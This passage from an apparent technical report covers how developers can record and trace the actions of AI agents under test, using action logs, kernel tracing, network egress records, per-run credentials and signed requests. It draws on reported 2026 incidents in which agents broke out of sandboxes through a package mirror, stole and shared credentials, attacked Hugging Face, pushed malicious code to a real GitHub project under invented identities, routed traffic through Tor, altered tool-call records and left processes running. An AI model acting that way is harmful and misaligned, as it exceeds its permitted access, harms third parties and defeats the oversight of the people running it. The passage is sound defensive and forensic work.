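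For these reasons, a trace works better as an index to the action log than as a replacement for it. A developer that relies on traces as its main record should turn off sampling and count the spans its software discards.

### Formats and tools by purpose

| Format or tool | Main purpose | Value in an investigation | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect logs | Evaluating models | Messages and tool calls for each attempt at a test | Activity that a tool didn't report |
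| Agent-tracing tools | Debugging and monitoring applications | Links between agents and services | Programs without tracing |
| Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework | Sharing security events between products | Searches alongside login and network records | Links between an event and the agent's task |
| Operating-system tracing | Observing processes, files and connections | Activity that the agent's own software missed | Events on remote systems |

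Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for evaluating models. Its logs record each attempt at a test item, including the messages, tool calls and score. Unlike OpenTelemetry, Inspect keeps this content by default, because evaluators need to check how a model reached its score. For tests like those behind the 2026 incidents, an Inspect log is probably the best starting point of the four.

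LangSmith and Langfuse, two typical agent-tracing tools, display model calls and tool calls as a tree, and developers can add their own spans. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) checked the documentation of these two and three similar products, and found no description of collecting process, file or network records independently, from the operating system. *NovaFabric* (2026) surveyed the documentation of eleven tools and found that none could prove cryptographically that a stored trace was unaltered, and none offered forensic replay, which means rebuilding a past run from stored evidence without calling the model again. Both papers promote their own systems, and a product may have features its documentation omits, but developers would be unwise to assume that a tracing product provides any of these features.

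The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework is a shared vocabulary for security events such as logins and network connections. It lets a security team search records from different products together, so it would be convenient for sending evidence to an affected party that already uses it. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that security schemas, audit logs and OpenTelemetry traces record local actions well but are insufficient for reconstructing everything an agent did with the authority somebody gave it, especially when it passed work to other agents. The paper proposes attaching a lasting delegation identifier to every event. OpenTelemetry doesn't define such an identifier, but its traces could carry one. The harness's run and parent-run identifiers would serve much of the same purpose, provided the developer copies them into every format it uses.

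### Observing agents from the operating system

A program has to ask the operating system to start another program, open a file or make a network connection, so software that observes these requests can record activity that the harness misses. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

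AgentSight reads the traffic between an agent and its model before encryption and after decryption, and records the processes, files and connections that follow. It uses three clues to link an action to a model response: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action comes soon after the response (the window is 100 to 500 milliseconds), and whether filenames, addresses or commands from the response reappear in the action. In one test where hidden instructions on a web page misled a coding agent, AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37 linked ones.

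These clues work less well for delayed effects. An agent can leave behind a file that an unrelated system program runs an hour later, after the agent has exited. Bao and colleagues' tool, AgentLoupe, gives each interaction with the model a label and attaches it to the files and connections the agent touches. Any process that later opens a labelled file inherits the label. In a test, the tool traced a scheduled job back to the model interaction that had set it up. The message-board post in the OpenAI incident, made hours after the agent's transcript ended, was a similar event. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss such cases, but they didn't compare the two tools on one. They also haven't measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or get lost.

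Agent-Warden also follows labels through files. Cui and colleagues gave an agent a scripted task in which an independent program later read a file the agent had produced. The Langfuse trace stopped at the file, while Agent-Warden rebuilt the whole chain in all 30 runs of each configuration. Every run used the same scenario, so this is good evidence that the result is repeatable but only weak evidence that the tool would work in other scenarios. Agent-Warden doesn't follow network connections, and it loses its labels when the machine reboots.

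ExecWeave's portable version takes snapshots of running processes at intervals, so it can miss short-lived processes. Wong and Chen tested it on processes lasting about 16 milliseconds. It found 18 of 30 with a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and none with a snapshot every 500 milliseconds.

| System | Measured by | Added running time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Zheng and colleagues | 0.4% to 4.9% | Three coding tasks, three runs each |
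| AgentSight | Bao and colleagues | 1.7% to 4.5% | Three coding tasks, five runs each |
| AgentLoupe | Bao and colleagues | 4.5% to 8.0% | The same three tasks |
| Agent-Warden | Cui and colleagues | 0.2% to 3.5% | Rapid, repeated process and file operations |
| ExecWeave, portable version | Wong and Chen | 62.3% to 408.8% | Short jobs heavy on files and processes |

The small differences in this table don't mean much. With its labelling switched off, AgentLoupe appeared to make one task 0.1% faster than no monitoring at all, which must be noise. ExecWeave's slowdowns look large partly because its test jobs normally took between 0.09 and 4.1 seconds, and the monitoring added roughly 0.4 to 2.6 seconds. The relative slowdown might be much smaller for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. On these figures, kernel-level tracing seems to add little enough delay for a developer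 to use it in every high-risk test.

Accuracy is a bigger concern than speed. When several processes could match a command, ExecWeave leaves the link blank. But if the real process is missing from the record and only one unrelated process matches, ExecWeave can link the command to that process by mistake. Wong and Chen therefore label such links as inferred. The same label would be useful in other tools, because a wrong link could lead a developer to notify the wrong company.

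Operating-system tracing also covers only the local machine, so it can record a connection to a company's database but not what the database did in response. It relies on the kernel, which Cui and colleagues assume the agent has not taken over. If an agent did take over the kernel, the developer would need a record made by equipment outside the sandbox.

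## Egress records: what left the sandbox and where it went

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, on 9 July 2026 two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls refused the connection. The agent had not taken over those controls, so an investigator could still trust their record of the attempt.

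Egress records come from equipment that the sandbox's traffic has to pass through, such as a name server, router, firewall or proxy. They don't depend on how the agent describes its work. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends that developers keep both network records and transcripts during high-risk tests, in enough detail to spot a breach of the network limits promptly.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

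The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learned about its own incident from network traffic. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks that a model tries to break into) and ran seven models on them for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

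AISI had connected these tests to the internet so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Its longer technical report calls internet access "a deliberate part of AISI's evaluation configuration" (quoted in Willison 2026, *Incident Report*). The prompt listed which networks were in scope but did not explain how agents could use the public internet, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*. Some prompts also wrongly listed the intended way into the range as out of scope. AISI thinks this error pushed agents towards other routes, but some agents with correct instructions also went out of scope.

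The most serious run lasted more than 30 hours. Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to the fictional target and found a real, unrelated project. It submitted a change containing malicious code, created a second identity to endorse the change, and sent messages and files to real developers. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the project's maintainer about the code, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), and the maintainer refused the change. Chaos Labs reports that in a separate run, Mythos 5 created 145 GitHub repositories and left an access token publicly visible, which agents in other runs found and used.

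The out-of-scope activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines involved. It then reviewed all 122 runs, which Chaos Labs says contained 212,840 messages. It also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI has found no resulting harm.

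The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran. Tor traffic from a test machine was suspicious whatever the agent was doing, so nobody had to predict that an agent would impersonate people on GitHub.

AISI was also lucky that the agent turned to Tor, because a system that checked only destinations might otherwise have raised no alarm. Much of the agent's activity used GitHub, which it had good reason to visit, and Stevens (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Attack* that creating an account, proposing a code change and sending an email are all legitimate actions. Stevens works for Darktrace, which sells network monitoring, but the point seems right.

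On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to the hacking evaluation, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that "you just don't test without monitoring". He sees a lack of monitoring as the common failure in the summer's incidents, but that explanation is a little too simple for OpenAI's case.

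Monitors that read the agent's reasoning could catch some of what network monitoring misses, but the evidence on them is mixed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's most serious run with simulated tools and several models. In the runs where a model continued the attack, it mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model, so a monitor triggered only by such remarks would have missed the rest. OpenAI calculates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating, while Mythos 5 tended to dismiss its targets as simulated.

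AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, announced that most evaluation work could resume, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of each test.

### What each kind of record contains

The package upload from the earlier action log might appear as follows in five kinds of egress record, if each were the only one in use. The values are again fictitious.

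```
NAME LOOKUP
time           09:21:07.702 UTC
asked by       sandbox 0192
name           PyPI's upload server
answer         203.0.113.20

FLOW RECORD (outgoing direction)
start / end    09:21:07.744 / 09:21:10.102 UTC
from           10.4.0.92, port 51844
to             203.0.113.20, port 443
protocol       TCP
sent           48,210 bytes in 41 packets

CONNECTION METADATA
server name    PyPI's upload server
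encryption     TLS 1.3
client         fingerprint typical of a Python program

PROXY LOG WITHOUT DECRYPTION
request        open tunnel to PyPI's upload server, port 443
decision       allowed

PROXY LOG WITH DECRYPTION
request        POST, examplepkg-0.0.2.tar.gz, hash 5d20b7
reply          200 (accepted)
```

Computers connect to numeric addresses, so a program that has only a name must look up the address on a name server. A log of these lookups is small and easy to search. It shows that the sandbox looked up a name and received a particular answer, but not that a connection followed. It omits connections to addresses the agent already had and repeat lookups answered from the sandbox's cache. Some programs encrypt their lookups and send them to an outside name server, so they don't appear in the developer's log. Developers can limit this by blocking the outside name servers they know about.

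Lookup logs are especially useful in tests with a fictional target. If a lookup on the public internet returns an address for the made-up company's name, the name probably belongs to somebody real. In Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional target and the real company had nearly the same name, and a lookup log could have shown which spelling the agent used.

Lookup records are easy to over-interpret. AISI's range had a shared store of recent lookups that included common services such as GitHub. In the replays, Mythos 5 often cited the GitHub entry as evidence that the GitHub maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues call this inference invalid, because a shared store doesn't show who made each lookup and many people use GitHub. A human investigator could make the same mistake, so the log needs to record which sandbox made each lookup.

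A flow record summarises the traffic between two addresses. Routers and firewalls often export flow records in IPFIX (IP Flow Information Export), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force. The device first sends a template listing the fields, then sends records in that layout, so a developer can choose which fields to collect. The usual fields are the addresses, ports, protocol, byte and packet counts, and start and end times. IPFIX normally describes each direction separately, so an upload and the server's reply produce two records.

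Even when web traffic is encrypted, a flow record shows that two addresses exchanged traffic, when they did and how much they sent. If an action log names only a file of scan targets, flow records can still supply the addresses. But they don't show what was sent. One address may also serve thousands of websites, so an investigator often needs the name lookup to tell which one the agent was trying to reach.

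Busy routers often examine only a sample of packets. If a router samples one packet in 1,000, the 41-packet upload above has about a 96% chance of leaving no flow record (0.999⁴¹), so developers should turn sampling off for agent sandboxes. Devices also split long connections into several records, so there can be more records than connections. IPFIX messages carry a running count of the records sent, which lets the receiving system detect missing records.

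Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, and the two computers exchange some readable information before the encryption starts. This connection metadata normally includes the server's name and a list of options the client software supports. The list differs between programs, so it is a rough fingerprint of the software that made the connection.

Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes a server running an AI gateway that repeatedly contacted a cryptocurrency-mining service. The traffic was encrypted, but the mining service's server name and the pattern of connections were still visible and triggered an alert. This metadata does not include the page, the account or the content. Encrypted Client Hello, a TLS extension, can hide the server name as well. The client also chooses which name to send, so the name is good evidence of the destination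 only when it matches the IP address.

A web proxy makes connections on the sandbox's behalf. For an encrypted website, the sandbox asks the proxy to open a tunnel to a named server, and the proxy logs the request and whether it was allowed. Unless the proxy decrypts the traffic, this log adds little to the connection metadata. The main advantage of a proxy is that the developer can block all web traffic that doesn't go through it. The proxy can also require a separate login for each run, so that its log shows which run made each request.

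A proxy that decrypts traffic presents its own certificate to the sandbox, which the developer has to configure to trust it. The proxy reads each request and encrypts it again for the real server. The log can then contain the full URL, the type of request, the content and the reply. In AISI's tests, this record would have distinguished downloading a tool from GitHub (usually a GET request) from proposing a code change (usually a POST). A proxy could have allowed the first and held the second for approval. The distinction isn't perfect, since a GET request can also send data out in its URL.

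Request-level records are useful for establishing when an agent wrote to an outside system. Some of OpenAI's research workloads could read internet pages through a web cache. According to the cache's log, the first confirmed file that OpenAI's agents wrote to an outside platform dates from 20:04 UTC on 26 May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

Decryption also has drawbacks. Some programs accept only a specific certificate and won't work through a decrypting proxy, so the developer must either block them or exempt them and be unable to read their traffic. The proxy handles every password and personal detail in the traffic, which makes its log sensitive. The proxy removes only the connection's encryption, not any encryption applied to the files themselves. During the Hugging Face incident, an agent encrypted a 16 MB private archive before uploading it. A decrypting proxy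 could record the size and destination of such an upload, but the contents would remain unreadable.

Full packet capture copies all the traffic that passes a point on the network. It shows exactly what each computer sent, so investigators can use it to answer questions that nobody anticipated when choosing log fields. A copy of encrypted traffic is of limited use without the temporary keys for each connection, and with current TLS, the server's permanent key can't decrypt an old recording. The developer has to save the temporary keys during the connection or capture the traffic inside a decrypting proxy. Packet capture also takes up far more space than the other records, so developers will probably reserve it for their riskiest tests.

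### Refused connections

Developers should log the connections they refuse as well as the ones they allow. IPFIX has a field for firewall decisions that includes a value for denied flows.

OpenAI's timeline shows how such a log can give early warning of a breach. The company rebuilt its package service after an earlier compromise and brought it back online on 6 July. At 12:56 UTC that day, three requests to reach outside addresses through the service failed. A request first succeeded about 35 hours later, and agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's production system on 11 July. If somebody had looked into the three failures, OpenAI would have had more than four days to stop the breach.

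Most blocked connections will be harmless, because ordinary software often tries to check for updates or report usage statistics. A developer can run an empty sandbox for a day, list what it tries to contact, and investigate any later blocked connection to a destination that isn't on the list.

A refusal is also useful to an affected party because it indicates that a particular request never arrived. It doesn't show that the agent stopped trying. The OpenAI agent whose request was refused on 9 July went on to reach the internet by another route.

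### Internal services as a way out

That route was a service the agents had permission to use. OpenAI's sandboxes got software packages from a package mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of packages from public registries. Mirrors are a common security measure because they save sandboxes from having to contact the registries directly. But a mirror usually has to fetch packages from the internet, so it has outside access that the sandboxes lack. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the mirror's software and used the mirror to send requests elsewhere. OpenAI calls the mirror the agents' principal way out to the public internet.

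In flow records, this looks like two unrelated events. The sandbox contacts the mirror, which is normal, and the mirror contacts an outside address, which is also normal. Only the mirror's own request log can connect the two. Developers should therefore treat the request logs of such services as egress records, and include:

- the sandbox and run that made the request
- the item or address it asked for
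- the outside address that the service contacted as a result
- the number of bytes in each direction
- the outcome, including refusals

Without this link, even a cooperative affected party can't identify the agent. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that the hostname of OpenAI's mirror had appeared in its investigation. This helped establish that the two companies were investigating the same incident. But a hostname shared by every sandbox can't be used to identify the run responsible, and many of OpenAI's workloads also shared one login to the mirror.

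Uploads to a package mirror should trigger their own alert. OpenAI gave its agents access to a mirror so that they could download packages, but the earliest known file they wrote to it dates from 20 April 2026, almost three months before the breach. If sandboxes have no reason to write to a mirror, a single upload is enough reason to investigate. The mirror also has to send its log to another machine immediately, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the mirror.

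Any shared service with outside access, such as a web cache, name server or cloud storage, can create the same problem. OpenAI now lists shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links among the possible alternative paths it is restricting. It has also removed the mirror from the research environment where the incident happened. A developer could start by listing everything a sandbox can reach, then check what each of those services can reach.

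Once traffic has left the sandbox, the developer's records cover only its first destination. On 12 July an OpenAI agent running code inside another company's application, hosted on the cloud service Modal, used that application to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. That transfer did not need to cross OpenAI's network. An agent later fetched the same file through the package mirror, and OpenAI's egress records could have captured that second copy. A developer that finds a connection to an intermediary such as the Modal-hosted application needs the intermediary's logs to learn whom it communicated with.

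### Linking a connection to a run

An outside address is of little use to an investigator who can't tell which agent contacted it. Several sandboxes often share one public address, and network equipment translates between that address and their private ones. To trace a connection back to a tool call, an investigator has to combine several records, as in this continuation of the example.

| Record | Question | Answer |
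|---|---|---|
| Outer firewall's flow record | Which public address and port made the connection? | 198.51.100.7, port 40211 |
| Address-translation log | Which private address and port was using them? | 10.4.0.92, port 51844 |
| Address assignments | Which container had that private address at 09:21:07? | Container c51e, in sandbox 0192 |
| Operating-system record | Which process had opened port 51844? | Process 8841, the upload program |
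| Action log | Which tool call had started that process? | Run 7f3a, action 1402 |

A container, an isolated package of software that shares the host machine's kernel, may last only minutes, and the next one can receive the same private address. The developer must therefore record when each address assignment starts and ends. Ports also get reused, sometimes within minutes. All of these systems need synchronised clocks, or the investigator may identify the wrong run.

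The operating-system record is the least reliable one if an agent has taken over the machine. The other network records still narrow the search to one sandbox, which identifies the run if each sandbox hosts only one. Giving every run its own sandbox and private address is probably the most useful thing a developer can do here, because the operating-system record is then helpful but not essential.

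A proxy or mirror interrupts this chain because the outgoing connection belongs to one of its own processes, so its log has to supply the missing step. Programs may also send several requests over one connection, so a single flow record can correspond to more than one tool call. The best way to separate these calls is by the time of each request, as recorded by a decrypting proxy or the program itself.

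### When the two records disagree

The action log and the egress records cover the same activity but are recorded in different places, so a developer can compare them automatically while the agent is still running. A mismatch is a warning even if neither record looks suspicious on its own.

| Mismatch | Harmless explanation | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Connection with no matching action | Software checking for updates | Background process, or a missing or altered log entry |
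| Action that should have used the network, but no connection | Command failed early, or used a stored copy | Traffic left by a route that nobody was recording |
| Destination differs from the one in the action log | Website redirected the request | Recorded command was not the one that ran |
| Far more data sent than the action should need | Repeated attempts after errors | Agent disclosed other data |
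| Connection after the run ended | Program slow to shut down | Agent left something running |

Some of these mismatches would have been detectable in the OpenAI incident, in which tool calls were altered and a background process kept running after its agent's transcript ended. An action log alone would not reveal the alterations or the process. But much of that traffic went to the package mirror, so a comparison that used only the outer firewall's records would have missed it.

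The comparison should trace each connection back to a tool call and raise an alert when it can't find one or when the destination isn't on the approved list. Counting entries isn't enough, because one scan command may legitimately produce thousands of connections and a long calculation may produce none. AISI's tests would have needed an approved list, because a connection to the internet was not unusual in itself.

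Before the first run of a test that is supposed to be offline, a developer can check the isolation by trying to reach a public address from inside the sandbox. During the test, the developer can raise an alert on any outside connection. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the public disclosures that followed its customer's announcement of 30 July all stemmed from the same problem in a single test scenario. An alert at any company using that scenario could have exposed the problem for all of them.

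## Matching an outside effect to the run that caused it

Egress records let a developer trace a tool call to the address it contacted. The affected party has to trace in the other direction, from an unfamiliar login or a file that none of its staff uploaded back to whoever was responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each investigated one end of an attack before discovering that they were working on the same case.

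### How OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but did not know which model was running it.

OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. It did so as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

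At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity around its package mirror. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym tests and began stopping them about five and a half hours later. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face, but the investigators found Hugging Face credentials in some of the files that the agents had been keeping in an account on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1.

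OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also come across the same Organization 1 account in its investigation, as well as the hostname of OpenAI's mirror. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

The hostname was the strongest of the three clues, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to involve OpenAI's internal mirror. The two replaced credentials were weaker evidence, because two attackers can steal the same credential, especially if it is already public. OpenAI's agents had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and the login for the Organization 1 account in a public archive of leaked text. OpenAI therefore treats the replaced credentials as showing only that the companies might be investigating the same incident.

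A routine request to replace some credentials revealed the connection. OpenAI might have found it on 17 July by asking Hugging Face which outside accounts and addresses the attackers had used, then searching its own records for them. This check takes little effort, and any developer testing agents that can hack should probably do it whenever a company reports an attack by unidentified agents.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

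The agents took over the publicly accessible Modal-hosted application and attacked Hugging Face's internal systems from there, rather than directly from OpenAI's network. While trying to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this intermediate machine.

Those logs became the backbone of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which describes how the company worked:

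1. Hugging Face took the agents' recorded actions from the intermediate machine and mapped them to shell commands and to answers submitted for the test.
2. It deciphered most of the encrypted material with the help of AI models that it could run itself.
3. It looked for corresponding events in its own platform logs, mainly from its API and the machines that process datasets.

The agents had sent command output back through datasets on Hugging Face's platform. A command on the intermediate machine could therefore have a matching entry in Hugging Face's logs, even though the two systems had no direct network connection.

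Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions dated between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Its replay of the attack gives the exact total as 17,613. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day and places 7,677 (44%) on 11 July, the day the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

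Fortune (2026) reports that most of these actions failed, so the total is much larger than the number of changes the agents made. The total also covers only what Hugging Face could recover. On 25 September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described almost a million shortened web links the agents had created and left public. The investigators reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from these links. Hugging Face knew the agents had used link shorteners but had not known about this collection. It told the investigators that the contents duplicated material it already had.

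A single script can appear in many copies, so the 80,000 pieces don't imply that Hugging Face missed most of the attack. But the links had been public for more than two months. Hugging Face could reconstruct most of what the agents did without knowing everywhere they had left copies.

Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent", although roughly 700 agents took part. This was a reasonable simplification for a company that saw the attack from outside, because many agents used the same intermediate machine and shared credentials. Matching each action to an individual run required OpenAI's records.

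### Comparing clocks

The two companies' timelines differ for the morning of 9 July. Hugging Face's timeline, according to Dubach, shows the agents running a command with full administrator rights on an outside machine at 04:01 UTC. OpenAI's timeline puts the first code execution on what appears to be the same machine at 08:30 UTC, and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34.

OpenAI's own timeline also shows that, at 03:32, an agent shared complete instructions for attacking the machine. This is easier to explain if some agent had already got in. OpenAI may therefore have lacked records of the earliest actions, or had records that it could not confirm. But the companies may also have defined the events differently.

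Investigators can test for a wrong clock because it would produce a steady difference between the two sides' times. They choose several events that both sides definitely recorded, such as uploads with matching file hashes, and compare the times. If the remote service's times are later by 42, 42 and 43 seconds, the investigators can subtract about 42 seconds from every remote entry. If another pair of entries still differs by seven hours, either the entries describe different events or one of the times is wrong.

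The upload of the first malicious dataset in the OpenAI incident would be a good reference point. OpenAI puts it at 04:35 UTC on 11 July, and Hugging Face could compare this with the time its platform received the file.

Small clock errors matter on busy services. If a service receives 20 similar requests a second, a timestamp accurate to within five minutes either way leaves 12,000 possible matches, while one accurate to within a second either way leaves 40. An account name or file hash will usually identify the right one among those 40.

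Synchronising clocks takes almost no effort. Computers usually do it with the Network Time Protocol, which regularly corrects their clocks against a time server. A sandbox without internet access needs a time server inside the developer's network. The harness should take its timestamps from a clock outside the sandbox, because an agent with administrator rights can change the one inside. The harness should also log the measured clock error at the start and end of each run.

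In the earlier package example, the harness recorded that the upload started at 09:21:07.690 and ended at 09:21:10.118. PyPI's upload time of 09:21:09 falls between them, as it should. If it fell outside that range, the developer would know to check the clocks before contacting anyone.

### Separate credentials and known addresses

If OpenAI had given each run its own login to the package mirror instead of a shared one, every entry in the mirror's log would have identified the run that received the login.

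OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the shared login when it rebuilt the mirror in early July. According to Willison, the agents then found parts of the mirror that required no login. Requests to those parts could not be matched to an account, so separate logins are useful only if the service requires one for every request.

Agents can also share credentials. On 10 July, an agent posted the 14 Hugging Face credentials to the message board for others to use. If an agent shares a login issued for one run with another run, the log will link anything the second run does with it to the first. The developer can reduce this problem by making each credential valid only from its own run's sandbox and only until that run ends. An attempt to use it elsewhere then fails, which gives the developer a useful alert.

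The main drawback is that the developer needs a system to issue, track and revoke large numbers of credentials. On outside services, a developer rarely needs a new account for each run, because many services let one account create several access tokens, but the service has to log which token each request used.

Activity is harder to match to a run when the agent used a credential it found itself. The 14 Hugging Face credentials belonged to Hugging Face's users, so a log entry for one of them would have pointed to an innocent customer. The developer can make the match only through the credential field in its own action log. A fingerprint of the credential is enough for this and avoids keeping another usable copy.

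Developers can also send all agent traffic through a fixed set of public IP addresses and publish the list. An affected party that finds one of these addresses in its logs then knows which developer to contact. Because many runs share each address, the developer still needs its address-translation records to identify the run responsible.

Fixed addresses are cheap, but some services will block them, which makes tests of an agent's real-world abilities less realistic. Fixed addresses also identify only traffic that comes directly from the developer. Much of the attack reached Hugging Face from the Modal-hosted application, whose address would not have been on OpenAI's list.

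### Signed requests

Anyone can put a false name in a web request. HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2024, lets the recipient check the name. The sender publishes a public key and uses the matching secret key to sign chosen parts of the request. The recipient then uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed those parts.

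Web Bot Auth applies this standard to automated programs. The operator lists its public keys in a directory on its website, and each request indicates which directory and key to use. A signed version of the package upload might contain the following, again with fictitious values.

```
SIGNED REQUEST (simplified)
request        POST to PyPI's upload server
key directory  on the developer's website
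key            fingerprint c19e
signed parts   request type, server name, directory, file hash, run reference
created        2026-05-14 09:21:07 UTC
expires        2026-05-14 09:22:07 UTC
run reference  q8z4-1d07
signature      computed with the developer's secret key
```

The short lifetime makes a copied request less useful to an attacker. Web Bot Auth identifies a program's operator but not the particular run, so the run reference is an addition. It could be a random value that only the developer can connect to run 7f3a. This would be one way to implement the agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed. A recipient could detect a forged identifier, which isn't possible with the `traceparent` header.

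Signing a request takes little computing time. Most of the work is in protecting the keys, replacing them regularly and keeping old public keys available so that investigators can check old requests. If a run uses the same reference with every service, the services can link the agent's requests, as they can with a trace ID, so the developer may want to use a different reference for each service.

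A signature shows that somebody with the key sent the request, but not that the developer approved of the action. Investigators can use it only if the recipient logs it.

An agent acting outside its instructions may also decline to identify itself. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 invented identities and sent traffic through Tor, so an agent like that can't be expected to identify itself truthfully. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, a consumer product, already signs its web requests, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident were research models in a test that was supposed to have no direct internet access.

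A proxy outside the sandbox can add the signature instead. It holds the secret key and signs outgoing web requests, so the agent doesn't have to cooperate and never handles the key. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, which has its own drawbacks. It also can't sign requests inside a Tor connection or traffic that doesn't use HTTP, so the developer would need to block both.

Relays are the main remaining gap. If OpenAI's network had signed requests as they left, the signatures would have reached the Modal-hosted application and gone no further. But Hugging Face retrieved logs from that machine, so if the application had kept the signatures, Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI around 13 July, a week before the companies made the connection. The signing proxy would have had to sit beyond the package mirror, because the agents gained control of the mirror and could have taken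 a key stored there.

| Measure | What a match identifies | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised clocks | A small set of possible actions | The service is busy and has no other identifier |
| Credential for each run | The run that received it | Agents share credentials or find others |
| Known outgoing addresses | The developer | Traffic goes through another company's machine |
| Signed requests | The developer, and the run if there is a run reference | A relay drops the signature, or the service doesn't log it |

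Developers should probably start with clocks and separate credentials, because both help even if outside services do nothing. Signatures become more useful as more services check and keep them.

### A ledger of outside effects

An action log is in time order, which is inconvenient for finding out what an agent left behind. An agent may register an account at action 1388 and last use it thousands of entries later. A ledger of outside effects solves this with one row for each thing the agent created, changed or used on somebody else's system. For the package example, the ledger might look like this.

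| Item | Origin | Remote system's identifier | State at last check | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Created at action 1388 | PyPI username and sign-up address | Active | Yes, PyPI can close it |
| Upload token | Used at action 1402 | PyPI's token number | Valid | Yes, PyPI or the account holder can revoke it |
| Package version 0.0.2 | Created at action 1402 | Package name, version and file hash | Removed | Partly, because other systems may have copies |

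Every row also needs the run identifier, the affected party and the time of the last check. The most important field is the identifier the remote system uses, because a service can search its records for a username, a repository or a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) but not for "run 7f3a".

The harness can create most rows automatically. It should add a row for each login, upload, post or other request that writes to an outside system, and mark the row "unconfirmed" until somebody checks it, as in the action log.

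The harness also has to read the arguments of each request. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agents made every destructive request to the company's cloud systems with the setting `DryRun=True`. This setting makes the cloud system simulate an action without carrying it out. A ledger based only on command names would list deletions that never happened. The agents did use the stolen credential, though, so that still needs a row.

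Published accounts of the 2026 incidents contain enough detail to show how varied the rows would be.

| Outside effect | What happened next | What remains difficult to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Draft change to a private Hugging Face code repository | Closed, with its branch deleted and nothing merged | The change had already triggered an automated job |
| Private data copied into public Hugging Face datasets | Hugging Face can delete the datasets | Other people may have downloaded them |
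| Files in the Organization 1 account | OpenAI preserved copies and removed the public files | Other people may have downloaded them |
| Requests for access to two restricted datasets, made on 26 May | Somebody has to withdraw or refuse them | Little, if somebody notices them |
| Shortened links created during the attack | Remained public for more than two months | Other people may have saved the contents |
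| Malicious pull request on GitHub | The maintainer refused it | Other people may have run the code |
| Messages and files sent to real developers | The UK institute and GitHub notified the GitHub users | Nobody can unsend them |

A developer could easily overlook the access requests. They did no damage, but if a dataset's owner approved one months later, the account would gain access that nobody had intended.

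OpenAI's responders did similar work on the company's own systems. In the early hours of 20 July, they shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories on the mirror that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI could list and delete these itself because they were not outside effects. For anything on another organisation's system, a developer needs the owner's cooperation and has to supply the identifiers.

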